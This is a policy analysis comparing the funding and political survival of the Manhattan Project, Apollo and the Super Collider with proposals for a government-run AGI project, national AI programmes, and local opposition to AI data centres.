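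The War Department paid for the Manhattan Project from army engineering funds and a vague budget line called "Expediting Production". In 1944 officials briefed a few leaders of Congress and asked them to approve more money without debate. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the hidden sum that year at $800 million and the number of informed legislators at seven or eight. The historian Barton Bernstein has accused Edmondson of making errors and presenting long-known facts as discoveries, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024). However, the evidence for the hidden budget line does not depend on her account, because Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described it at the time.

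Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, also makes clear that the project's purpose was secret but its existence was not. About 120,000 people worked on it, and members of Congress heard from constituents about waste and expensive housing. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman inspect the plutonium works in Washington state.

In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more about the project. The House was due to debate a spending bill within days. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them he did not know the nature of the project himself. Patterson recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and offering a tour to four discreet members chosen by the leadership. Engel eventually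 visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Congress could still cut off the money, and officials had to keep persuading individual members not to do so.

The project may not have needed secrecy to get its funding. Two weeks before the meeting with Engel, Patterson had told another House subcommittee, in closed session, that the project had already cost $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several further questions, and the members did not object. During a war, the word of respected officials may have been enough. Nobody can know how the whole Congress would have voted if it had been told what the money was for and how uncertain the result was.

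The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, against an original estimate of about $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Even against Bush's later figure of $400 million, the cost grew about fivefold, far more than the collider's did. An overrun therefore cannot explain a cancellation by itself, because someone with the power to refuse funding must also know about the overrun and care more about the cost than about the result.

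Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, finds that about 80% of the project's spending went on plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The government owned the uranium and plutonium these plants produced and was the only customer for them. In 1946 it handed its atomic work to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

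### Apollo and public opinion

Congress funded Apollo openly, through the same kind of yearly vote that later ended the collider. It agreed to pay in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space, and kept paying even though much of the public thought the programme too expensive.

A Gallup poll in May 1961 found 33% in favour of spending on a moon landing and 58% against, according to Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*. The poll question, which the National Academies' *Pathways to Exploration* (2014) reproduces, put the cost at $40 billion, or about $225 a person. Apollo eventually cost $19.4 billion, about half that estimate.

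Later polls were not much more favorable. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that throughout the 1960s most Americans thought Apollo was not worth its cost, except in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53% thought it was. That figure had fallen to 39% by April 1970, according to a Harris poll cited in The New Atlantis. Harris described the cost as $4 billion a year for nine years, which again was far more than Apollo's own budget. Pollsters also changed their wording between surveys, so small changes in the results mean little. Approval came mostly in hindsight, with the share who thought the landing had been worth the money rising from 47% in 1979 to 77% in 1989, according to Scientific American.

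Immergut argued about doctors and health insurance that opposition matters when it reaches someone who can stop a bill. Unfavourable polls didn't block Apollo's budget because, in the early 1960s, the people who could have stopped it wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Launius concludes that politicians chose Apollo for "hard-edged political reasons" and that spaceflight was a substitute for military confrontation.

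Apollo's timetable also helped it survive. Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of the decade, and spending peaked in the 1966 budget year, three years before the landing. By the time Apollo faced the most competition for money from the Vietnam War and efforts to reduce poverty at home, Congress had already paid for much of the equipment, so stopping would have saved less and wasted more than it would have earlier. The collider was much more vulnerable, since the government had spent less than a fifth of the expected total when Congress cancelled it.

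Apollo's clear goal protected the programme until astronauts walked on the Moon. By then the United States had won the race, the argument for large budgets was much weaker, and Congress had an obvious place to stop. NASA made its last lunar landing in December 1972.

### What protected the successful projects

The Congressional Research Service compared both programmes with federal research on energy technology, which grew after the oil crisis of 1973.

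| Programme | Budget years | Cost in 2008 dollars | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $22 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | $98 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology research | 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of the economy at their peaks, 0.4%. Apollo took a larger share of federal spending because the government was a much smaller part of the economy in the 1960s than during the war. In an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the current American size, 0.4% would be $120 billion a year. That would be large for a public science project but small beside current private spending on computing, at about a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expected to invest in 2026.

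The collider never approached this scale. The $640 million in dispute was less than 0.05% of federal spending, so the country could have afforded it. Riordan's conclusion that the collider was too expensive for one nation makes more sense as a judgement about politics. Physicists could not give Congress as strong a reason to pay for it as there had been for Apollo.

American leaders backed the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and Apollo because they feared Soviet control of space. The Superconducting Super Collider had a less threatening rival. If Europeans found the Higgs boson first, American physicists would lose prestige, but they could still read the results and even work on the European machine. The end of the Cold War further weakened the case for the collider, since Congress no longer had a hostile power to outdo.

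A fixed goal also helps, because supporters can show progress and everyone knows when the spending will end. It doesn't guarantee survival, since the collider had a clear goal and Congress still cancelled it. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including cheap fuel, secure supplies and a cleaner environment. It also needed private buyers to want the results, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. Congress never cancelled energy research outright, but observers generally regard it as less successful than the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

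The main evidence that a project benefits from having few approvers is the Manhattan Project, but Apollo went ahead without that condition. Spreading the work over many districts helped the space station, but the army concentrated its spending on the bomb in a few remote places. Neither condition was necessary in every case, and they look more like substitutes. Legislators need their own reasons to vote for a project that Congress debates openly, so such a project needs more local beneficiaries than one that few legislators understand.

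### Evidence from other large projects

Three famous American projects cannot establish a general law, because people remember them for their striking outcomes and because the supposed conditions for success tend to occur together. War brought the Manhattan Project a dangerous rival, secrecy and a clear goal at once, so nobody can separate their effects. The cases do rule out the claim that veto points always make large public projects fail, because Apollo passed through them every year for more than a decade.

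The collider's rising price was not unusual for a public project. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and final costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. Estimates did not become more accurate over the 70 years the study covered. Honest errors should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and should shrink as forecasters learn from them, so the researchers concluded that promoters often understate costs deliberately to win approval.

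If they are right, veto points influence the estimates. A promoter who expects a project to be rejected at its honest cost has a reason to give a low figure, and a legislature that votes every year can punish the deception later. Other researchers dispute how much of the error is deliberate, since optimism and design changes after approval also cause overruns. The sample is also limited to finished projects, because the researchers needed a final cost for each, so it shows that overruns are common but not how often they lead to cancellation.

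Private projects overrun too. Private investors financed the Channel Tunnel between England and France, which cost about 80% more to build than forecast. Traffic fell far below expectations, and lenders eventually gave up much of what they were owed. Iridium, a satellite telephone company backed by Motorola, spent about $5 billion and went bankrupt in 1999, nine months after starting its service. Trains still run through the tunnel, and new owners bought Iridium's satellites for about $25 million and kept them working. Both projects were complete before their companies ran out of money, so creditors had something to sell. If investors lose confidence halfway through construction, a private project can end up as useless as the unfinished Super Collider tunnel in Texas.

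## Proposals for a government-run AGI project

Several writers and an official commission want the United States to pursue AGI as it once pursued the atomic bomb, but they mean quite different things by this. A government could take control of the leading laboratories, hire them as contractors or share the cost with allies. It could also leave the laboratories alone and build its own public model.

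### What the proposals would do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-run AGI project in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and presented it mainly as a forecast. He expected officials to realise around 2026 or 2027 that AGI was close and to become frightened. A government project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

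Aschenbrenner doubted that a start-up could stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, and he thought no chief executive should command what he expected to be the most powerful weapon in existence. He cited the Covid pandemic as a precedent for a sudden change of policy, since Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks of officials dismissing the threat. In his view, the government could form a joint venture with laboratories and cloud companies without nationalising them, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

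As of December 2026, with two years of the forecast left to run, the laboratories have not merged and Congress has not provided the trillions. In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it is a task force that has 120 days to write a report and will do no AI research.

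The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top recommendation of its November 2024 report. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI-related orders the highest priority rating. Multiyear contracts would reduce the risk of Congress cancelling the project in a yearly vote, as it did with the Superconducting Super Collider. The commission did not settle who would own the resulting models or whether other companies could keep training their own.

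In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies. The partners would buy a generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot worked, they would repeat it with a larger cluster and gradually absorb the remaining private projects. The US government would make the main decisions, but allies could object or leave. Allies would get access through an API or through licensed organisations that held the weights under strict security.

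Schneier and Sanders (2023) made a much smaller proposal in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*. They wanted federal agencies to develop models that any business, nonprofit or individual could build on, while chips, data centres and most applications stayed private. They rejected the cheaper option of licensing models from technology companies because the public would then have no control over how the companies trained them.

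| Proposal | What the state would own | What it would fund | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Possibly nothing, but it would command the work | Chips and power, at a cost of trillions of dollars | Private control of superintelligence and its military uses |
| The commission's programme | Not specified | Contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies | Not specified |
| Allied partnership | A share of a computing cluster and its models | Part of a cost in the hundreds of billions, with allies and companies paying the rest | Nothing outright, but it could buy up the best chips |
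| Public option | Publicly developed models | Training and expert staff | Nothing, though private developers would face regulation |

Schneier and Sanders put the cost of training a competitive model at more than $100 million, which was reasonable in 2023 but is far too low for a frontier model now. But their proposal doesn't require a frontier model. A public model a year or two behind the best could still be useful to a small business or a university, although it would give the government no control over AGI.

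### How large a national project could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Arden Berg and Anson Ho estimated that by the end of 2027 a national project could, if money were no obstacle, complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations (FLOP), about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. They expected ordinary growth to reach this scale about two years later.

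They began with a budget of $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of American GDP. That was the share of the economy that the whole of NASA received at its peak, about double the share for Apollo alone. They assumed that 80% would go on hardware. At 2025 prices, one dollar bought enough of NVIDIA's H100 chips to perform 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. Three years of purchases would then provide:

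0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

Less precise arithmetic would double the chips' speed, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assumed that they would reach 40% of the doubled speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A budget at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would halve that to 6 × 10²⁸, still 3,000 times the number used to train GPT-4.

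As a check, Berg and Ho used projections of NVIDIA's sales to estimate how much AI hardware the United States would have by the end of 2027. Their estimate was the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The headline figure lies between the two results, but the project would need practically every AI chip in the country to reach the higher one, leaving almost none to run models for paying customers.

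Such a cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. The estimate relies on newer chips being far more efficient than the H100, since 27 million H100s would need about 34 gigawatts at the rated power of their servers. Berg and Ho noted that developers planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and thought the government could direct much of it to the project. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, so the government would have to move unusually fast.

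Berg and Ho acknowledged that they assumed "ample investment and political support" and ignored how the project's own orders would raise prices. They also noted that developers normally run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that money cannot speed up every step. A war over Taiwan might persuade Congress to pay for the project but also cut off its supply of chips.

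The deadline has also become unrealistic. The calculation spreads the spending over three years, and the government had not started by December 2026. A project that began now could reach the same scale by the end of 2027 only by taking over chips that private companies already own or have ordered.

### Private spending and the Manhattan Project's share of GDP

The capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect for 2026 equals about 2.4% of American GDP, six times the share that either the Manhattan Project or Apollo reached at its peak.

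The comparison makes the companies' effort look larger than it is, because they spend this money around the world and not all of it on AI. If half went to AI facilities in the United States, a fraction chosen for illustration, the share would be 1.2%, still three times that of the Manhattan Project. The companies also duplicate one another's work and use many of their chips to serve customers, whereas General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could direct all its money towards one result.

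Even with these corrections, the figures show that the American economy can afford a project of this size, but not that a government could raise the money. Investors buy shares in AI companies because they expect a return, while Congress would have to tax or borrow. Belfield thought officials would see little reason to replace willing private investors with public debt. Governments borrowed heavily for the world wars and the pandemic, but he expected them to treat AI more like climate change, a long-term problem on which they have preferred to encourage private investment.

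Buying the laboratories would cost more than running the project. Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $3 trillion at their latest valuations. Spending the same share of today's economy each year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would take 25 years to reach that total. The purchase would not include Google's laboratory or the cloud companies' data centres. The government could pay less if it waited for a crash, but by then the project might seem less urgent.

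### Chips and staff

Private companies already own most of what a government AGI project would need, whereas the army had to build its own plant to enrich uranium on an industrial scale because nobody owned one in 1942. NVIDIA designs the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and cloud companies install them in data centres whose capacity they have promised to customers years ahead. Belfield therefore assumed that a public project would have to order the next generation of chips rather than compete for the current one.

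Foreign governments could obstruct the project too. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other parts of the chipmaking process. Belfield argued that allies have reason to expect a place in the project because they could slow a purely American one by withholding supplies. He doubted that they would obstruct it much, because several rely on the United States for defence.

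The researchers may be harder to move than the chips. To protect the project well against foreign spies, they would have to undergo intrusive background checks, accept limits on travel, and work in small windowless rooms without personal phones. Many government sites also exclude foreigners, a serious drawback in a field that recruits worldwide. Belfield expected such rules to damage recruitment and slow research. Researchers also receive much of their pay in company shares, and a project that took the most valuable work away from their employers could lower the value of those shares.

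Scientists accepted similar conditions at Los Alamos because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Some AI researchers might join because they fear China, but the government cannot count on it. A merged laboratory without its best staff would fall behind despite having many chips.

### Appropriations, consent and secrecy

A government-run AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $120 billion a year. That is under 2% of all federal spending, but 6–7% of the roughly one quarter that Congress decides through its annual bills, which also pays for the armed forces. The White House asked for $1.2 billion, a hundredth of that amount, for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget year, and both chambers of Congress rejected the figure, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

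We can't predict what Congress would do in an emergency from its refusal in peacetime. Aschenbrenner assumed that a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, would change members' minds. But after such a shock, Congress might restrict AI rather than buy more of it.

Public approval may not be essential, since Congress funded Apollo even in years when most Americans thought it too expensive. But moon rockets didn't threaten anyone's job, and their launch sites took up little land. An AGI project would need large data centres and power plants, and therefore the cooperation of the places that host them. Belfield goes further and argues that AGI may bring changes so profound that they require democratic consent, whoever pays for it.

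The government also could not hide the project's existence. Satellites can photograph a data centre that uses more power than New York City, and utilities, builders and suppliers would know about it. The government might be able to conceal the project's training methods and results, as the War Department concealed the purpose of its famously large factories. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress to be informed this time and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. Supporters of his version would therefore have to win an open debate over its funding.

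### How the Defense Production Act could shut out private developers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The government does not have to own the companies to use either power.

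Together, the two powers could stop private developers from training new frontier models. The president would first declare an AGI project necessary for national defence. Officials would then place priority orders for NVIDIA's newest chips and for time in the largest data centres. Suppliers would have to serve the project first, and if its orders used up the available capacity, OpenAI or Anthropic could not get enough chips to train a new frontier model, though they could still use older models and train smaller ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, called this a possible de facto ban that might have much the same result as nationalisation. As global chip production grew, the government would have to buy more chips to keep others out.

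She also noted that the Act's literal wording seems to allow such measures, but that people dispute whether they are feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield read the Act more narrowly, as a way to put government orders first rather than to direct an industry. He expected an administration to seek willing partners, partly to avoid long lawsuits.

Before using the Act to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. A company that sued could dispute whether a race to AGI meets these conditions when the Pentagon can already buy access to frontier models. It could also cite recent Supreme Court rulings that agencies need clear permission from Congress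 to make decisions of great economic importance. The government would reply that Congress wrote the powers broadly on purpose, and that judges usually defer to the president on defence.

The best-known precedent favours the companies. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. But Truman took control of the mills, while a priority order leaves a company in charge of its business. No court has decided whether a long series of such orders could amount to a seizure.

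The Act is also less powerful than some plans for a national project assume. Berg and Ho suggested that the government could use it to requisition electricity from nearby power plants, but the part that authorised requisitions lapsed in 1953. Most of the rest expires unless Congress renews it, and the project would still need money for every order it placed. The Act could therefore give a president faster access to chips, as the Pentagon recognised when it threatened to use the law against Anthropic in 2026, but Congress would still control spending and researchers could still resign.

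### Does the government need to build AGI itself?

Governments seldom take over an industry just because its products matter in war. A bomber needs steel, electricity and jet engines, and private companies make most of these openly. The state protects the designs that turn ordinary inputs into a weapon. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control almost every stage of making them.

Whether AGI would resemble electricity or a nuclear weapon depends on how much work remains after training. If a model becomes militarily useful only when the armed forces connect it to secret data and equipment, the government can buy the model and guard the data and equipment. If a model can design weapons or break into networks on request, anyone who steals the weights has most of the capability, so the government would have good reason to control training from the start. Frontier models have uses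 of both kinds, and the comparison with electricity becomes weaker as they need less human help.

Even so, a government could demand strict security from private laboratories without running them. Aschenbrenner used Boeing as a model, and acknowledged that his project would rely far more on private companies than any earlier programme for weapons of mass destruction. He disagrees with those who favour ordinary procurement mainly over who gives the orders and whether anyone else may compete.

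Adam Thierer opposes any form of state control, from full nationalisation to "soft" versions such as government shareholdings. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that officials with a stake in the industry would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He says general taxes and regulations could deal with the same concerns.

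His argument is strongest against a single national laboratory, because if its leaders backed the wrong method, nobody else would have the chips to try another. It is weaker against a public option, which would add a competitor. Frontier AI also already has few competitors. Belfield estimated that his proposed partnership would reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one, which would be a real loss of variety, but a much smaller one than reducing an industry of hundreds of firms to one.

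The best argument for public control is legitimacy: a company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders, yet their decisions about AGI could affect everyone, and people outside the company can't vote them out. Belfield adds that competition pushes companies to release systems quickly while other people bear part of the risk. Private ownership offers little protection against either problem, even under a cautious chief executive.

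A national project would have its own legitimacy problem, since American officials would be making decisions for billions of people who cannot vote in American elections. It could also give one administration a dangerous amount of power at home. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a US national project and light regulation of private companies. They thought a national project would be better than light regulation at keeping AI from terrorists and criminals, but more likely to lead to war or lasting authoritarian rule.

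Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He placed the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility, where private projects came first because they already exist. These rankings are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but they describe the problem well. An allied project would have the most checks on its power, but it would also need the most people to agree to it.

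Some proposals would deliberately add veto points. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended that Congress create an expert board with the legal power to refuse a new training run, and rules that would let technical staff trigger an emergency pause. Such a board could stop a dangerous model, but it would also give the project's opponents a place to apply pressure, as Immergut found that Swiss referendums did for opponents of national health insurance.

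Some technology executives have discussed state control. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would face nationalisation if they eliminated white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. According to Futurism, Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better for the government to build AGI, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He speaks with some authority about OpenAI's dealings with Washington, but he risked nothing by saying this, and OpenAI has continued to seek private funding.

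### What governments fund now

The US government's largest civilian AI programme, the Genesis Mission, began with an executive order in November 2025. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up science. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as an effort to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". The programme links researchers with government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models.

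About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the government's flagship programme, FedScoop reported in November 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invest about $5 billion every two and a half days. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion to the programme, largely as computing time and free use of their models, so even this programme relies on models that private laboratories trained.

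The Genesis Mission has 297 first-year projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In October, the department gave 12 of them $159 million for work such as simulating a fusion device and extracting rare-earth metals (listed in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*). These grants average about $13 million each, and none would pay for a frontier model.

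The programme's future funding is uncertain. A Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis-related work in three Energy Department offices in 2027. A stopgap law, due to expire on 11 December, held the department to its 2026 budget. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, calls it a ten-year effort that cannot reach its full scale without Congress. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has also had to deny reports that his office is taking money from other research.

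Other governments also spend mainly on infrastructure, chips and domestic companies.

| Programme | Announced budget | What it pays for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, United States | More than $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from industry | AI for scientific research | 297 projects by October 2026; funding for 2027 unsettled in November |
| National AI industry fund, China | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Shares in AI companies | Established January 2025 |
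| Third national chip fund, China | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Domestic chip production | Established May 2024 |
| AI gigafactories, European Union | €20 billion (about $21 billion when announced) | Four or five very large computing centres | EU governments approved the legal basis in January 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years | Subsidised computing, start-ups and Indian models | Approved March 2024; more than 38,000 chips available by late 2025 |

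These budgets cover different periods and mix spending with promises, so ranking them by size means little. The European sum is a target, and much of it is to come from private partners. Each centre would have about 100,000 advanced chips, which is a lot for a public facility but far fewer than the 27 million in Berg and Ho's calculation. India lends computing power to selected companies, which build models suited to Indian languages. It pays for access and some technical independence at a price it can afford, without trying to control frontier AI.

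China comes closest to having a state strategy for the whole industry, and its chip fund alone is many times larger than the Genesis Mission. But the state did not run the laboratories that made China's best-known models. Alibaba is a listed company, and a private hedge fund financed DeepSeek. Schneier and Sanders regard the country's technology giants as extensions of the state in practice. That is a better description of the government's power to give them orders than of how their research was funded.

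### Does China have fewer veto points?

In principle, the Chinese government could start an AGI project much more easily than the American government could. The Communist Party's leaders control the legislature, the courts and the largest banks. No opposition party can cut the budget, and a company has little chance of winning a lawsuit against the government.

Chinese ministries and provinces bargain over money and can delay projects they dislike. The government argued for decades over the Three Gorges Dam before sending it to the legislature in 1992. About a third of the delegates opposed the dam or abstained, an extraordinary protest by Chinese standards, but construction went ahead. The long delay came before the leaders had agreed, and once they had, a dissatisfied minority could not stop the work. In the United States, a majority in one chamber of Congress could end the Super Collider.

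China's AI spending shows another weakness. A project is easier to start when few people can refuse it, but the money is also easier to waste. Local governments followed national policy by building many data centres, some of which stood nearly empty, and in 2025 Beijing began trying to restrain construction. The chip fund's managers had fewer legislators to satisfy than an American agency would, and several of the managers came under investigation for corruption in 2022.

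Foreign governments may have the most effective veto over a Chinese AGI project. The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the Chinese government cannot quickly reverse that. Chinese officials have sometimes made the shortage worse by telling companies not to buy the NVIDIA chips that the United States did allow, to support domestic manufacturers. A government that wanted AGI as fast as possible would probably let its laboratories buy every chip they could get.

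## Local opposition to AI data centres

Private AI developers don't need Congress to renew their budgets every year, but they do need land, electricity and permits, which local or state officials can refuse. In 2025 and 2026 American communities stopped data centres that would have cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike the physicists behind the Super Collider, though, a company can usually try again somewhere else.

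### Approvals that a data centre needs

| Approval | Who can refuse it | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | City council or county board, and sometimes voters directly | Stops construction at that site |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator or state utility commission | Leaves the site without public electricity, though the company may generate its own |
| Air permit | State environmental agency | Stops generators that would pollute too much |
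| Water supply | Local water utility or state water agency | Forces the company to change the cooling system or move |
| Tax relief | Local government or state legislature | Raises the cost without forbidding the project |

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes a delay to the power supply planned for an Oracle campus in New Mexico. The developers planned two gas-fired power systems and asked for a limit on each system's nitrogen oxide emissions just below the 250 tons a year at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators postponed their decision by three months and ordered a hearing.

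Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas from a new pipeline. In March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May federal regulators opened a full review of the route, after the pipeline company failed to get clearance from the state's historic preservation office in time. These officials had to rule only on the pipeline, not on whether New Mexico should have the data centre. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, whereas Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

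### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, publishes one of the most widely quoted counts of data centre projects that local opponents have blocked or delayed. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years and included $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. News reports often fail to distinguish between the two. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), for example, describes $130 billion of construction as "stopped", although the figure includes delays.

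Heatmap Pro, a data service from the climate publication Heatmap, and a firm called Relae both count only cancellations that follow local opposition. The table combines their figures with Data Center Watch's. It takes the figures from Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

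| Counter | Period | Outcome counted | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | At least 4.7 gigawatts |
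| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The dollar totals are rough. Heatmap Pro attributes about half of its $260 billion to the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for the same three months. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap Pro thinks its total is too low. But developers also announce projects they could never have financed, and cancelling one of those costs the industry little. Data Center Watch describes its research as nonpartisan, but it sells its detailed reports and so has a commercial interest in the subject seeming important.

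Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* reports that 99 of 770 planned American data centres faced opposition in January 2026, and that about 40% of those that faced sustained opposition were cancelled. By the autumn, that share had risen to about half.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think such counts are a poor guide to how much computing power companies will have. Over the six months to June 2026, they changed their year-end forecast for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented facilities by less than 5%. They argue that most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, because it sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, but it checks construction against satellite images rather than relying on announcements. The analysis predates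 the summer surge in cancellations and the pause in Texas.

Local opposition is only one reason data centres open late. Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected 30–50% of the 140 data centres due to open in 2026 to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes.

### A blocked project in Virginia and a completed approval in Michigan

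In 2026 Amazon paid George Washington University $427 million, about four times the assessed value, for a 122-acre campus in Loudoun County, Virginia. The zoning seemed to allow data centres. In late July the company filed a site plan for four buildings with more than 800,000 square feet, and a county supervisor promised to fight it "every step of the way". By September the county and Amazon disagreed about what the zoning permitted.

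In October Amazon agreed never to build data centres on the land and not to sue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Washington Post. It will turn most of the campus over to housing and other uses, give Loudoun County 25 acres worth about $65 million, and pay $5 million into a housing fund. Loudoun already has roughly 233 data-centre buildings, which brought in about $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year, 39% of the county's budget. That income may have made it easier for the county to refuse Amazon's project.

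The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle on farmland in Saline Township, Michigan. The township's board refused to rezone the land in September 2025. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use, and the board settled within weeks. Fortune reports that construction of the $16 billion project began soon after the board's vote. State regulators approved the project's electricity contracts in December.

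Both outcomes depended on more than how many residents objected. Saline is a small township that would have had to pay for a long lawsuit against a well-funded developer. Amazon could have sued Loudoun too, but it has invested more than $63 billion in the county since 2011 and will need the supervisors' goodwill again.

### The Texas pause

Texas is the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed the industry. By summer 2026 large electricity users had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of demand to the state's main grid, more than five times its record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres. On 3 August Abbott told the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs that grid, and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre seeking a connection and to approve no more until the audits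 were finished.

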